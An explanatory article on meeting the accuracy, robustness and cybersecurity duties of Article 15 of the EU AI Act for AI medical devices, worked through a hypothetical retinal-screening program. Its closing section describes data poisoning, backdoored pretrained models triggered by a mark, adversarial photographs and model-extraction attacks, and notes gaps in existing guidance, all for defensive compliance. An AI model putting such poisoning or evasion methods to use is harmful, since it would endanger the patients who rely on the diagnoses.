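# Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI medical devices under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

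## Which medical devices must meet Article 15, and from when

An AI medical device is a medical device that is, or contains, an AI system. Examples include software that checks X-rays for fractures and an insulin pump that uses a learned model to set the dose. Two bodies of EU law apply to such a device at the same time.

Two EU regulations older than the AI Act cover medical devices of every kind. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), governs most of them, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) governs in vitro diagnostic devices such as blood tests. Both sort devices into classes by risk and require the manufacturer to show before sale that the device is safe and performs as intended, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated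 to check the evidence.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and covers all sectors. It bans a few practices, and most of its detailed requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, are only for "high-risk" AI systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed several of its dates.

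Article 15, the last of those requirements, says a manufacturer must design a high-risk AI system to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy (how often its outputs are right), robustness (how well it performs despite errors, faults or unfamiliar conditions) and cybersecurity (resistance to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance) throughout its life. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, sets no numerical threshold for any of the three.

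Manufacturers rely largely on guidance to understand how the AI Act and the device laws fit together. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, and its counterpart under the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board, endorsed a joint set of 36 questions and answers, MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025). The document is not binding and does not state the European Commission's official position; only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. It is still the closest there is to an agreed reading, although the Digital Omnibus has superseded its dates. It also explains that the "manufacturer" in the device laws is the "provider" in the AI Act.

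One hypothetical example is a program that reads photographs of the retina from patients with diabetes and returns either "refer to an eye specialist" or "do not refer". It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause loss of sight. The manufacturer sells the software on its own to clinics that already own a camera. Under the MDR it is in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III).

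### The test in Article 6(1)

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so a manufacturer must first classify its system. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which for a medical device means one involving a notified body. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A of Annex I, which lists the laws whose products must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Products covered by Section B, such as aircraft, meet those requirements only through their own sectoral law.

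The retinal program meets the first condition because it is itself a product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as the product itself if it goes on the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the Annex I laws. The program meets all three criteria, so it does not also have to be a safety component.

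Whether the AI is a safety component matters when it is part of a larger device. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for the product, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first part of this definition, so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose.

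Suppose a camera maker builds the retinal algorithm into its camera. The European Commission counts false negatives, false positives, drift and delays as malfunctions, provided the danger in the product's actual context is more than theoretical. A missed case of retinopathy delays treatment, so the algorithm is a safety component. An AI feature that dims the camera's screen to save power is not a safety component. A feature that picks the sharpest of several photographs is a harder case, but Article 6(1b) covers it if it lets through blurred images on which the algorithm then misses disease. The Commission similarly treats an AI system that tunes a gas boiler for efficiency as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

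The narrower definition gives makers of equipment with some AI in it what the law firm Taylor Wessing calls "welcome scope to exclude purely ancillary AI features", but it does not help a manufacturer whose whole product is diagnostic software.

The second condition turns on the device's class. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, and in a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm. Diagnostic software therefore almost always needs a notified body. (An assessor might well argue that the retinal program belongs in class IIb, since a missed case can end in blindness. The answer under the AI Act would be the same.) MDCG set out the consequences class by class:

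| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, self-certified | No | No |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house device of a health institution | No | No |

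A self-certified class I device falls outside Article 15 because its manufacturer declares conformity without a third party. A retinal program that a hospital writes and uses only in-house, under the conditions of Article 5(5) of the MDR, also falls outside Article 15, though the MDCG has promised further guidance on such devices.

In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats self-assessment as equivalent to third-party assessment where a sectoral law allows it only to manufacturers who apply official standards. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that manufacturers of class I software cannot rely on self-certification to avoid high-risk status, because the MDR does not make self-declaration conditional on such standards. That reason seems to support the opposite conclusion. Without the condition, self-declaration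 is not equivalent to a third-party check, so the MDCG's view that class I software is not high-risk stands. In any case, a manufacturer cannot choose class I to avoid the AI Act, because the MDR's rules determine the class.

A device's MDR class decides whether its AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not change the MDR class, as both the MDCG and the Commission have confirmed. The two laws classify risk differently, so the retinal program is both a fairly low-risk device under the MDR and a high-risk system under the AI Act.

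### One file and one assessment

A manufacturer of a high-risk device deals with one assessor and keeps one technical file for both the AI Act and the MDR. Article 8(2) of the AI Act allows manufacturers to include the Act's testing, reporting and documentation in their existing MDR documentation and procedures, and the MDCG strongly encourages this. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation, which the Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, describes as one technical file with the information that both laws require. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) also allow manufacturers to combine the Act's risk management and quality management with those under the MDR. For the retinal program, the study that measured how many diseased eyes it detects goes into the file once and serves as evidence under both laws.

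Even with merged paperwork, the device must comply fully with each law, unless the Commission uses its new power to limit overlapping duties. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to merge the paperwork in practice.

Article 43(3) combines the AI Act assessment with the MDR assessment, as Article 8(2) does for the technical documentation. The manufacturer follows the MDR procedure for its device's class, and within that procedure the notified body checks compliance with Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Some points of the Act's Annex VII also apply, which entitle the notified body to see the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, access the trained model.

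The MDR still determines how closely a particular device is examined before sale. For class IIa, the notified body examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each category, and the MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies under the AI Act. If the maker of the retinal program has several similar products, the notified body may certify the program without examining its technical documentation, but the program must still comply with Article 15.

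Bodies already notified under the MDR may also assess AI systems, provided that their existing notification covered certain requirements of the AI Act, including independence and staff who know AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article does not state explicitly whether a body that applied in time can still assess AI systems if it is awaiting a decision when Article 15 starts to apply six months later. Recital 18 adds to the uncertainty because it describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it at about the application deadline. A manufacturer planning a launch in late 2028 should ask its notified body early whether it has applied, and for what. Designations will carry codes for types of product and technology, and the retinal program needs a body whose designation covers both medical devices and AI that processes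 images.

The assessment would be easier with harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, and a manufacturer who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to argue from the text of the law that its methods are good enough. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. There is no harmonised standard for Article 15 yet.

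### The dates, and devices already on sale

Article 15 applies to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council postponed it by a year because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Some devices may face an earlier date. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk regardless of product law, and the requirements apply to these from 2 December 2027. The list includes emergency triage of patients, so triage software can be high-risk under both product law and Annex III, and a self-certified class I device can be high-risk under Annex III alone. Osborne Clarke also point out that the Commission's draft treats a system that infers the stage of a disease from a patient's gait as biometric categorisation, another Annex III use. A retinal photograph is arguably biometric data of the same sort. Under Article 43(3), a device that is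 high-risk on both grounds follows the MDR's procedure. Article 113, which sets the dates, has no rule for such devices, so a manufacturer launching one between the two dates would be prudent to work to the earlier date.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. In 2025 the MDCG applied "on the market" to each unit separately, as EU product law usually does, so every copy sold after the date would have had to comply. Under Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, however, a manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the date may keep selling others without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A recital guides interpretation and does not itself make law, but this one is explicit and more recent than the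 MDCG's answer.

Suppose the manufacturer of the retinal program sells its first licence in March 2027, with an MDR certificate and no assessment under the AI Act. It can keep selling the same version to new clinics after 2 August 2028, and Article 15 will not apply to those copies.

In 2029 it retrains the model on photographs from a newer type of camera. Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 defines a significant change in design. The closest concept in the Act is "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on that concept. The manufacturer should treat the retrained version as a significant change, because retraining can alter the output for any patient and the old accuracy figures no longer describe the product. It could argue that the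 program's purpose and architecture are unchanged, but this argument is weaker. The retrained version then has to meet Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements in full, and pass the combined assessment, before it goes on sale. Correcting a typing error on the results screen would not trigger these obligations.

Article 43(4) may make later updates easier for systems that continue to learn after sale. The manufacturer can describe future changes in advance, and changes that the notified body checked at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The 2027 version could not use this route because it never had an initial assessment under the AI Act.

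Even if the manufacturer had not changed the program, it might still have had to comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, whether or not the design has changed. It would presumably cover a screening programme run by a regional health authority. Whether an ordinary public hospital counts as a "public authority" is less clear. In countries where most hospitals are public, the answer determines how long unchanged systems stay exempt.

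## Showing that the device is accurate and robust

Once Article 15 applies to a device, its manufacturer needs evidence of accuracy and robustness in the technical file. Much of that evidence should already be there, because Annex I of the MDR, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), sets general safety and performance requirements for every device. Point 1 requires the manufacturer to make a device that achieves its intended performance and suits its intended purpose.

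Other points are closer to the wording of Article 15. Point 15.1 requires diagnostic devices to have sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose, and manufacturers to indicate the limits of accuracy. Point 17.1 requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and manufacturers to limit the risks from a single fault. Point 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, and to verify and validate it.

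The table lists the manufacturer's duties in Article 15(1), (3) and (4) alongside the nearest MDR requirements. Article 15(2) instead requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

| Duty in Article 15 | Nearest MDR requirement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate level of accuracy, 15(1) | Annex I points 1 and 15.1; clinical evaluation | Same |
| Appropriate robustness, 15(1), and resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, 15(4) | Annex I points 14.2(d), 17.1 and 17.2 | Partly covered |
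| Consistent performance over the life cycle, 15(1) | Annex I points 3 and 6; post-market surveillance | Partly covered |
| Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, 15(3) | Annex I points 15.1 and 23.4 | Partly covered |
| Backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, 15(4) | Annex I points 4(b) and 17.1 | Same |
| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning, 15(4) | None specific; general risk management under point 3 | New |

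These ratings interpret the two texts, and a notified body may disagree with some of them. Robustness is only partly covered because point 17.1 deals with faults, and a model can fail on images from an unfamiliar camera even when nothing is broken. Point 6 covers performance under the stresses of normal use over the device's lifetime. This suits a hip implant better than software, which does not wear out but can perform worse as the patients and equipment around it change.

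Point 23.4 and Article 15(3) differ slightly on what the instructions for use must say about accuracy. Point 23.4, in the version on EUR-Lex, requires the "performance characteristics of the device" and mentions a claimed degree of accuracy only as an example, for devices that measure something. The retinal program classifies photographs and arguably measures nothing. Article 15(3), in the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, explicitly requires the manufacturer to declare both the levels of accuracy and the metrics used.

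### Choosing and declaring the accuracy figures

MDCG treats accuracy and robustness as essential aspects of performance, although the AI Act does not use the term "clinical evaluation", the MDR's name for a manufacturer's assessment of the clinical data on its device. It reads the AI Act as adding accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight to what the manufacturer has to validate. MDCG's answer also cites Article 9(8), which requires the manufacturer to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, but the answer gives no figures.

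Suppose the manufacturer of the retinal program sets its threshold before the test. It decides that the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must not reach below 85%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the program refers, specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, and the interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. The manufacturer then tests the program on 1,000 patients whose photographs it did not use for training or tuning:

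| Patients | Correct results | Rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, all cameras | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| Healthy, all cameras | 720 of 800 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Diseased, one camera model | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Diseased, all other models | 136 of 140 | 97% | 93% to 99% |

The program passes when results from all cameras are combined. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "accuracy" in Article 15 as a goal that different metrics can measure, with the choice left to the manufacturer. The share of all results that are correct is a poor metric here. The program scores 90% on it (904 of 1,000), but in a population where 5% of patients have the disease, a program that cleared everybody would score 95% without detecting a single case. The manufacturer should instead declare sensitivity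 and specificity in the instructions, with their intervals, because they measure the two kinds of error separately.

Clinics will also want to know how often a referral is right. In the test set, about 70% of referrals were right (184 of 264), but only because one patient in five had the disease. A clinic that screens 1,000 patients of whom 50 have the disease will see 46 correct referrals and 95 false alarms, so only about 33% of its referrals will be right, even though the software is no worse. The manufacturer should give the 33% figure alongside the assumption that 5% of patients have the disease, and an assessor should object to instructions that give only the 70% figure.

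Nolte and colleagues point out that Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall. MDCG want the data to represent the intended patients (by age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition, among other things) and the "measurement inputs", which for this program are photographs from particular cameras. Article 13(3)(b)(ii) also requires the instructions to mention known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, which here include the weak camera model.

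### The weak camera

Robustness is meaningful only once someone specifies what should stay stable and what might disturb it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". Its medical example is computed tomography, where a system may have to cope with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. The retinal program's sensitivity should stay stable when the camera changes, but it falls by 17 percentage points.

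Twelve of the 16 missed patients were photographed with one camera model, which was used for only 60 of the 200 diseased patients. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between accuracy under ordinary conditions and accuracy under changed ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that the same AI model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. In the camera example, if specificity is the same on all cameras and 5% of patients have the disease, the share of correct results drops by less than one percentage point on the weak camera model. A manufacturer that tracked only this share would probably overlook the problem.

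The 92% sensitivity is an average over the mix of cameras in the test, but a clinic typically owns one camera. At 5% prevalence, a clinic with the weak camera model would miss about ten diseased patients in every 1,000 people screened, compared with four on average and between one and two with the other models. If half the customers owned the weak model, average sensitivity would be about 89%.

Before changing anything, the manufacturer should check whether the camera caused the problem. Perhaps one hospital used that camera model, and its patients had earlier and fainter disease. Photographing the same patients with that camera and another would settle this.

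If the camera is the cause, point 4 of the MDR's Annex I requires the manufacturer, in order of priority, to reduce the risk through safe design, take protective measures where appropriate, and inform users about the remaining risk. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a warning in the instructions in place of a fix that it could reasonably make. It could retrain the model on photographs from that camera, correct the colours before the model processes them, or refer patients photographed with that camera on weaker signs of disease, which would cause more false alarms.

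Whatever it chooses, it needs new patients for the retest, because good results on the same 60 might only show that the program now fits those 60. A smaller sample also requires a higher detection rate. To keep the interval above 85%, the program would have to detect 57 of 60 new diseased patients (95%), or 180 of 200 (90%).

If the fix is not ready at launch, the manufacturer can restrict the product. The program can read the camera model from the image file and refuse photographs from the weak one, and the instructions can list the supported models. Points 14.1 and 23.4(q) of Annex I to the MDR already require manufacturers to state restrictions on combining devices. Under Annex II, software validation must also cover every hardware configuration that the manufacturer names in its information for users. If a device has to be connected to others to work, the file must contain proof that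 it meets the requirements when connected. An assessor could therefore have objected to the camera result under the MDR alone.

With the weak camera model excluded, sensitivity in the test is 97%. Because the manufacturer chose which cameras to keep after seeing the results, it would do better to confirm that figure on new data before declaring it. It also has to recalculate specificity for the remaining cameras.

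A third option is to keep the camera and declare a separate figure of 80% for it. That would be honest, but 80% would be hard to defend as an "appropriate" level when the same program reaches 97% on other equipment.

### Errors, faults and fail-safe plans

Article 15(4) also covers more ordinary failures, including those from interaction with people and other systems, while Article 15(5) covers attacks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the robustness requirement with specific checks, including stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, mechanisms that detect changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which testers inject faults into a realistic copy of the working environment.

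For the retinal program, testers could submit blurred photographs, damaged files and two photographs of the same eye, or cut the network connection halfway through an upload. They should test the whole product, because the import software could attach a correct result to the wrong patient. Nolte and colleagues stress that Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most research on robustness deals with models alone, and they conclude that a manufacturer must assess each component separately.

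In all these tests, the dangerous outcome is a "do not refer" result that looks normal. A simple fail-safe is to return no result and send the photograph to a human reader. Under Article 15(4), manufacturers "may" use backup or fail-safe plans, but point 17.1 of the MDR requires appropriate means to reduce the risks after a single fault. In practice, the retinal program therefore needs some such measure.

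However, a manufacturer could raise the program's measured sensitivity by having it reject every difficult photograph. The instructions should therefore state how many photographs the program rejected in the test and how they were counted in the accuracy figures.

### Keeping the level after sale

Performance must also stay consistent throughout the life cycle. An unchanged model can lose accuracy when its inputs change, which engineers call drift or distribution shift. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images look different. The MDCG links representative data to controlling drift and expects manufacturers to identify patient groups for whom the model may underperform over time.

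Monitoring is hard because clinics find out whether the program was right mainly for the patients they refer. A specialist examines those patients and reports which referrals were correct. Nobody examines the patients the program cleared, so missed disease goes undetected until a patient loses vision.

The referral rate is of little use for detecting a fall in sensitivity. At 5% prevalence and 92% sensitivity, the program refers about 141 of every 1,000 patients. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would refer about 135, and most clinics would not notice the difference.

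The better method is to have specialists read a random sample of the photographs that the program cleared. Among 1,000 such patients, they should find about five with the disease if sensitivity is still 92%, and about 12 if it has fallen to 80%. One clinic cannot easily provide such a sample, so the manufacturer has to pool data from many clinics and break the results down by camera model. It should also track the share of rejected photographs, which can be measured without a specialist and may rise soon after a clinic changes its equipment. The plan belongs in the post-market surveillance documents that the MDR already requires. For the AI Act, the MDCG says manufacturers should also monitor logs, feedback from clinics and interactions with other AI systems.

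The manufacturer should decide in advance what result will trigger action. For example, it might investigate if specialists find more than eight missed patients in 1,000, and stop supporting a camera model if the investigation confirms a fall in sensitivity.

Manufacturers usually correct drift by retraining the model, but this can improve performance on one camera and worsen it on another. The manufacturer should therefore test every new version on all supported cameras, using data from patients never included in training. It also has to assess the change under both the AI Act and the MDR because, as MDCG explain, a "substantial modification" under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under the MDR. For systems that keep learning after sale, MDCG expect the clinical evaluation to take account of the changes that the manufacturer planned. International device regulators are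 preparing guidance on such plans, and EU guidance will probably be based on it.

For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) also requires the manufacturer to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible and to address any that remain. This is the one duty with no specific MDR counterpart. A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the retinal program updated itself on the clinics' records and treated every patient without a diagnosis as healthy. If it cleared a diseased patient, that patient would never see a specialist and would be recorded as healthy, and the program would learn from the record to clear similar patients. The random sample of cleared patients would help here too, because it supplies correct diagnoses that do not depend on the program's decisions.

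The rule on feedback loops mentions only systems that continue to learn, but Nolte and colleagues argue that a loop involving a model that no longer learns may still breach Article 15(1) if it reduces accuracy. A screening programme can create such a loop without any fault in the software. The first round finds most of the patients with the disease, who then leave screening for treatment. If 2% of the patients in the next round have the disease, only about 16% of those referred will have it, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The manufacturer should at least warn clinics about this.

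### The missing threshold

Article 15 does not set a minimum level of accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues criticise its provisions as general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They argue that manufacturers must therefore interpret the law themselves, which risks arbitrary results.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "robustness" or "lifecycle", or explain how to measure "consistent" performance. Consistency could be measured by the variance of a metric over time, with low variance counting as consistent. Low variance alone cannot be sufficient, since a program that detected 60% of diseased patients every month would be perfectly consistent. Nolte and colleagues also accept that the tolerable variance depends on context.

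The Act also seems to set two different levels. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile them by treating the first as the general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness. Taken literally, "as possible" would have no end, because a manufacturer can always test one more camera. They therefore read it together with Article 9, which allows a balance between requirements and accepts some residual risk. The MDR is clearer on a similar phrase. Point 2 of its Annex I explains that reducing risks "as far as possible" means doing so without harming the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer could sensibly justify its limits in the same way, for instance if training on very poor photographs made the program less accurate on good ones. (Researchers disagree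 about whether that trade-off is unavoidable.)

The main reply to this criticism, as Nolte and colleagues explain, is that Article 8(1) requires the level to follow from the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The retinal program is for screening, where a false alarm leads to an unneeded appointment but a missed case may lead to loss of sight, so sensitivity deserves more weight than specificity. The state of the art is what comparable programs and human readers achieve on similar patients. If they detect about 90% of cases, the manufacturer can defend a sensitivity of 92% but not 80%. The required level can rise as competitors improve, so the manufacturer has to review it regularly.

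This reply is convincing for accuracy, because no single number could suit both retinal screening and insulin dosing, and manufacturers have long had to argue that their accuracy is "sufficient" under the MDR. It is less convincing for robustness. A manufacturer can compare its sensitivity with published results, but there is no agreed list of what a retinal program must withstand, such as how much blur or how many camera models. Two notified bodies could therefore reasonably demand different tests of the same product. Until there is such a list, the manufacturer's best protection is a written justification of its thresholds and test conditions, dated before the test.

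### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could supply some of what is missing, but work on accuracy and robustness has been slow. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first covered both subjects in one draft, prEN 18229-2. Comments on the draft were due by 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's project page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the same number under the title "Transparency".

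Accuracy and robustness now have separate projects. Part 4, on accuracy, began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. Both parts were still under development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain delayed AI standards could go to publication after a positive public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. It is uncertain whether the two new parts will benefit.

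Even if the standard is published on time, it may not settle how to test the retinal program. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues expect such general standards to leave too much open, and propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that manufacturers can extend. A separate draft on evaluating computer vision systems, prEN 18281, may be more useful for a program that reads photographs. For robustness, CEN and CENELEC have already adopted an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. The report surveys methods for assessing neural networks, but following it creates no legal presumption that the device complies with Article 15.

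## Securing the device and its AI model against attack

Tests of accuracy and robustness do not cover deliberate attempts to make the retinal program fail, but the MDR and the AI Act both require the manufacturer to prepare for them. The MDR's rules mostly protect the computer system around the model, while Article 15(5) of the AI Act also covers attacks on the model itself and on its training data. In the examples below, clinics send their photographs over the internet to a server that the manufacturer runs.

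### The MDR's rules on IT security

The MDR's most important security requirements are in Annex I. Point 14.2(d) requires the manufacturer to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks of harmful interaction between software and its IT environment. Point 17.2 requires developers to follow the state of the art and take into account principles that include information security. Point 17.4 requires the manufacturer to set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Point 23.4(ab) requires the manufacturer to include these minimum requirements in the instructions for use.

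Point 18.8 requires the manufacturer to protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. The point is in a chapter on active devices, which need a source of energy, but the MDR counts software as an active device. The IVDR has no equivalent of point 18.8, although its version of point 17.4 also mentions unauthorised access.

These points are short and give no method. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), usually cited as MDCG 2019-16, gives one, but it is not binding. The current version dates from July 2020. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026), a consultancy's explanation from August, still lists that version, as does Espinosa's *The EU MDR & IVDR Cybersecurity Guide*, updated in November 2026.

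There is some pressure to revise the guidance. NEMECYS, an EU-funded research project, applied it in four case studies and recommended changes for the next version. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, also welcomed further development of the framework through guidance and standards in its *Letter on cybersecurity* (2026).

### From design to incident report

The procedure starts with secure design. MDCG wants several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that one failure does not expose the whole device. It gives 18 examples of security capabilities, including automatic logoff, malware detection and encryption of data in transit. The device should depend as little as possible on the hospital's own security. The retinal program's server should therefore check who is uploading a photograph, even if the clinic has a good firewall.

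Security measures can also endanger patients. Blanking a screen protects personal data, but MDCG warns against it on a monitor that shows vital signs.

The next step is security risk management, which has the same stages as safety risk management: analysis, evaluation, control and a review of the remaining risk. The manufacturer lists what an attacker would want and how they could reach it, then ranks the weaknesses. If a security risk could affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must also include it in the safety risk assessment. The risk that someone could steal retinal photographs would stay in the security file, but the risk that someone could alter them also belongs in the safety risk assessment.

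MDCG assumes that an attacker may eventually find and use any exploitable weakness, so the manufacturer cannot dismiss one just because nobody has used it yet. The manufacturer does not have to weigh benefit against risk for each weakness separately, because the MDR requires one overall judgement for the device.

Testing then shows whether the protections work. MDCG mentions tests of individual security features, scans for known vulnerabilities, penetration tests (in which authorised experts try to break in) and fuzz tests, which feed software malformed data to see whether it crashes. Other tools check for open-source components with known problems.

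The instructions for hospitals cover whatever the manufacturer could not build into the device. For the retinal program, they would list supported operating systems, the network connections that the firewall must allow, and how to install updates. Because the manufacturer hosts the photographs, its documentation must also state where and how it stores them. MDCG calls security a "joint responsibility" of manufacturers, hospitals and others, but only manufacturers have legal obligations for it under the MDR. Without sufficient justification, a manufacturer should not use requirements for the hospital's network to compensate for a weakness in its own product.

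After sale, the manufacturer has to collect information on security incidents, new vulnerabilities (including those in other companies' components) and changes in attackers' methods. It then updates the risk assessment and, where necessary, the software. Delays can expose a device to attack. In one of MDCG's examples, attackers reach an X-ray machine because lengthy testing delayed a patch.

Some attacks also have to be reported to the authorities. Under the MDR, a serious incident is one that led, might have led or might lead to death, serious deterioration of someone's health or a serious public health threat. Article 87 sets the deadlines, which run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident:

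| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Suppose the manufacturer learns on 3 March that an intruder altered photographs and that the program wrongly cleared two patients. If a specialist found the disease in both patients in time, the manufacturer must still report by 18 March, because the incident might have led to loss of sight. If one patient has already lost sight, the deadline is 13 March.

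A software update that reduces the risk of a serious incident is a "field safety corrective action", which the manufacturer must normally report beforehand. Routine patches do not need a report. For less serious incidents, Article 88 requires a report only if their frequency or severity increases significantly and this could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

MDCG gives examples of which security incidents are serious. If an intruder manipulates traffic between a device and a hospital's image archive, the incident is serious because it could cause a false diagnosis. An employee who copies patient data onto a USB stick causes no safety harm, so the MDR does not require a report, though data protection law may. The examples are less consistent on delays. MDCG classifies an attack that shuts down an MRI scanner as not serious, because patients can be scanned elsewhere, but classifies one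 that makes an X-ray machine unavailable as serious. For retinal screening, a one-day outage would rarely be serious, but one lasting several months could be.

### The five threats in Article 15(5)

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk AI system must withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how people use it, what results it gives or how well it performs. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of AI-specific attack or weakness.

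The Act describes these five only briefly. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), defines some of them more fully.

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data. Someone with access to a hospital's archive could relabel photographs of diseased eyes as healthy before the hospital sends them to the manufacturer. The program would then learn to classify similar patients as healthy.

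In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component. Manufacturers usually start with a general image model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to retinal photographs. An attacker who altered the general model could make the finished program clear every photograph that contains a particular mark.

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err. Attacking a model with them is also called model evasion. CEN and CENELEC define adversarial examples as inputs with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A retinal photograph might look normal to a doctor but contain faint changes that switch the model's output from "refer" to "do not refer".

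Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret. An attacker might study the program's answers to work out whether a particular patient's photographs were in the training data, or to build a copy of the model. Neither attack changes the program's output directly, but an attacker with a copy could prepare adversarial photographs unnoticed.

Model flaws are the least clear of the five, and the Act does not define them. The term can sensibly be read as weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker could exploit. For example, if most of the training photographs showing no disease came from one clinic whose logo appears in the corner, the model might learn to treat the logo as a sign of health. Anyone who added the logo to a photograph could then get a patient cleared. The weak camera model described earlier is a robustness problem unless someone exploits it deliberately.

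The word "appropriate" limits what the manufacturer has to do. Team-NB argue that states are behind a good proportion of the threats to medical devices, and that companies cannot match their resources through passive defence alone. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a screening program need not withstand a foreign intelligence service, but that argument would not excuse a weak password.

### What the MDR guidance would miss

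MDCG 2019-16 does not name any of the five threats, but its general method would catch some versions of them, provided the manufacturer counts the model and the training data among the things an attacker might want.

| Threat | The method would probably catch | The method would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An intruder in the manufacturer's training archive | False labels already in a hospital's data on delivery |
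| Model poisoning | A pre-trained model with a published vulnerability | A tampered model that nobody has reported |
| Adversarial examples | A photograph altered between clinic and server | A photograph altered before an authorised upload |
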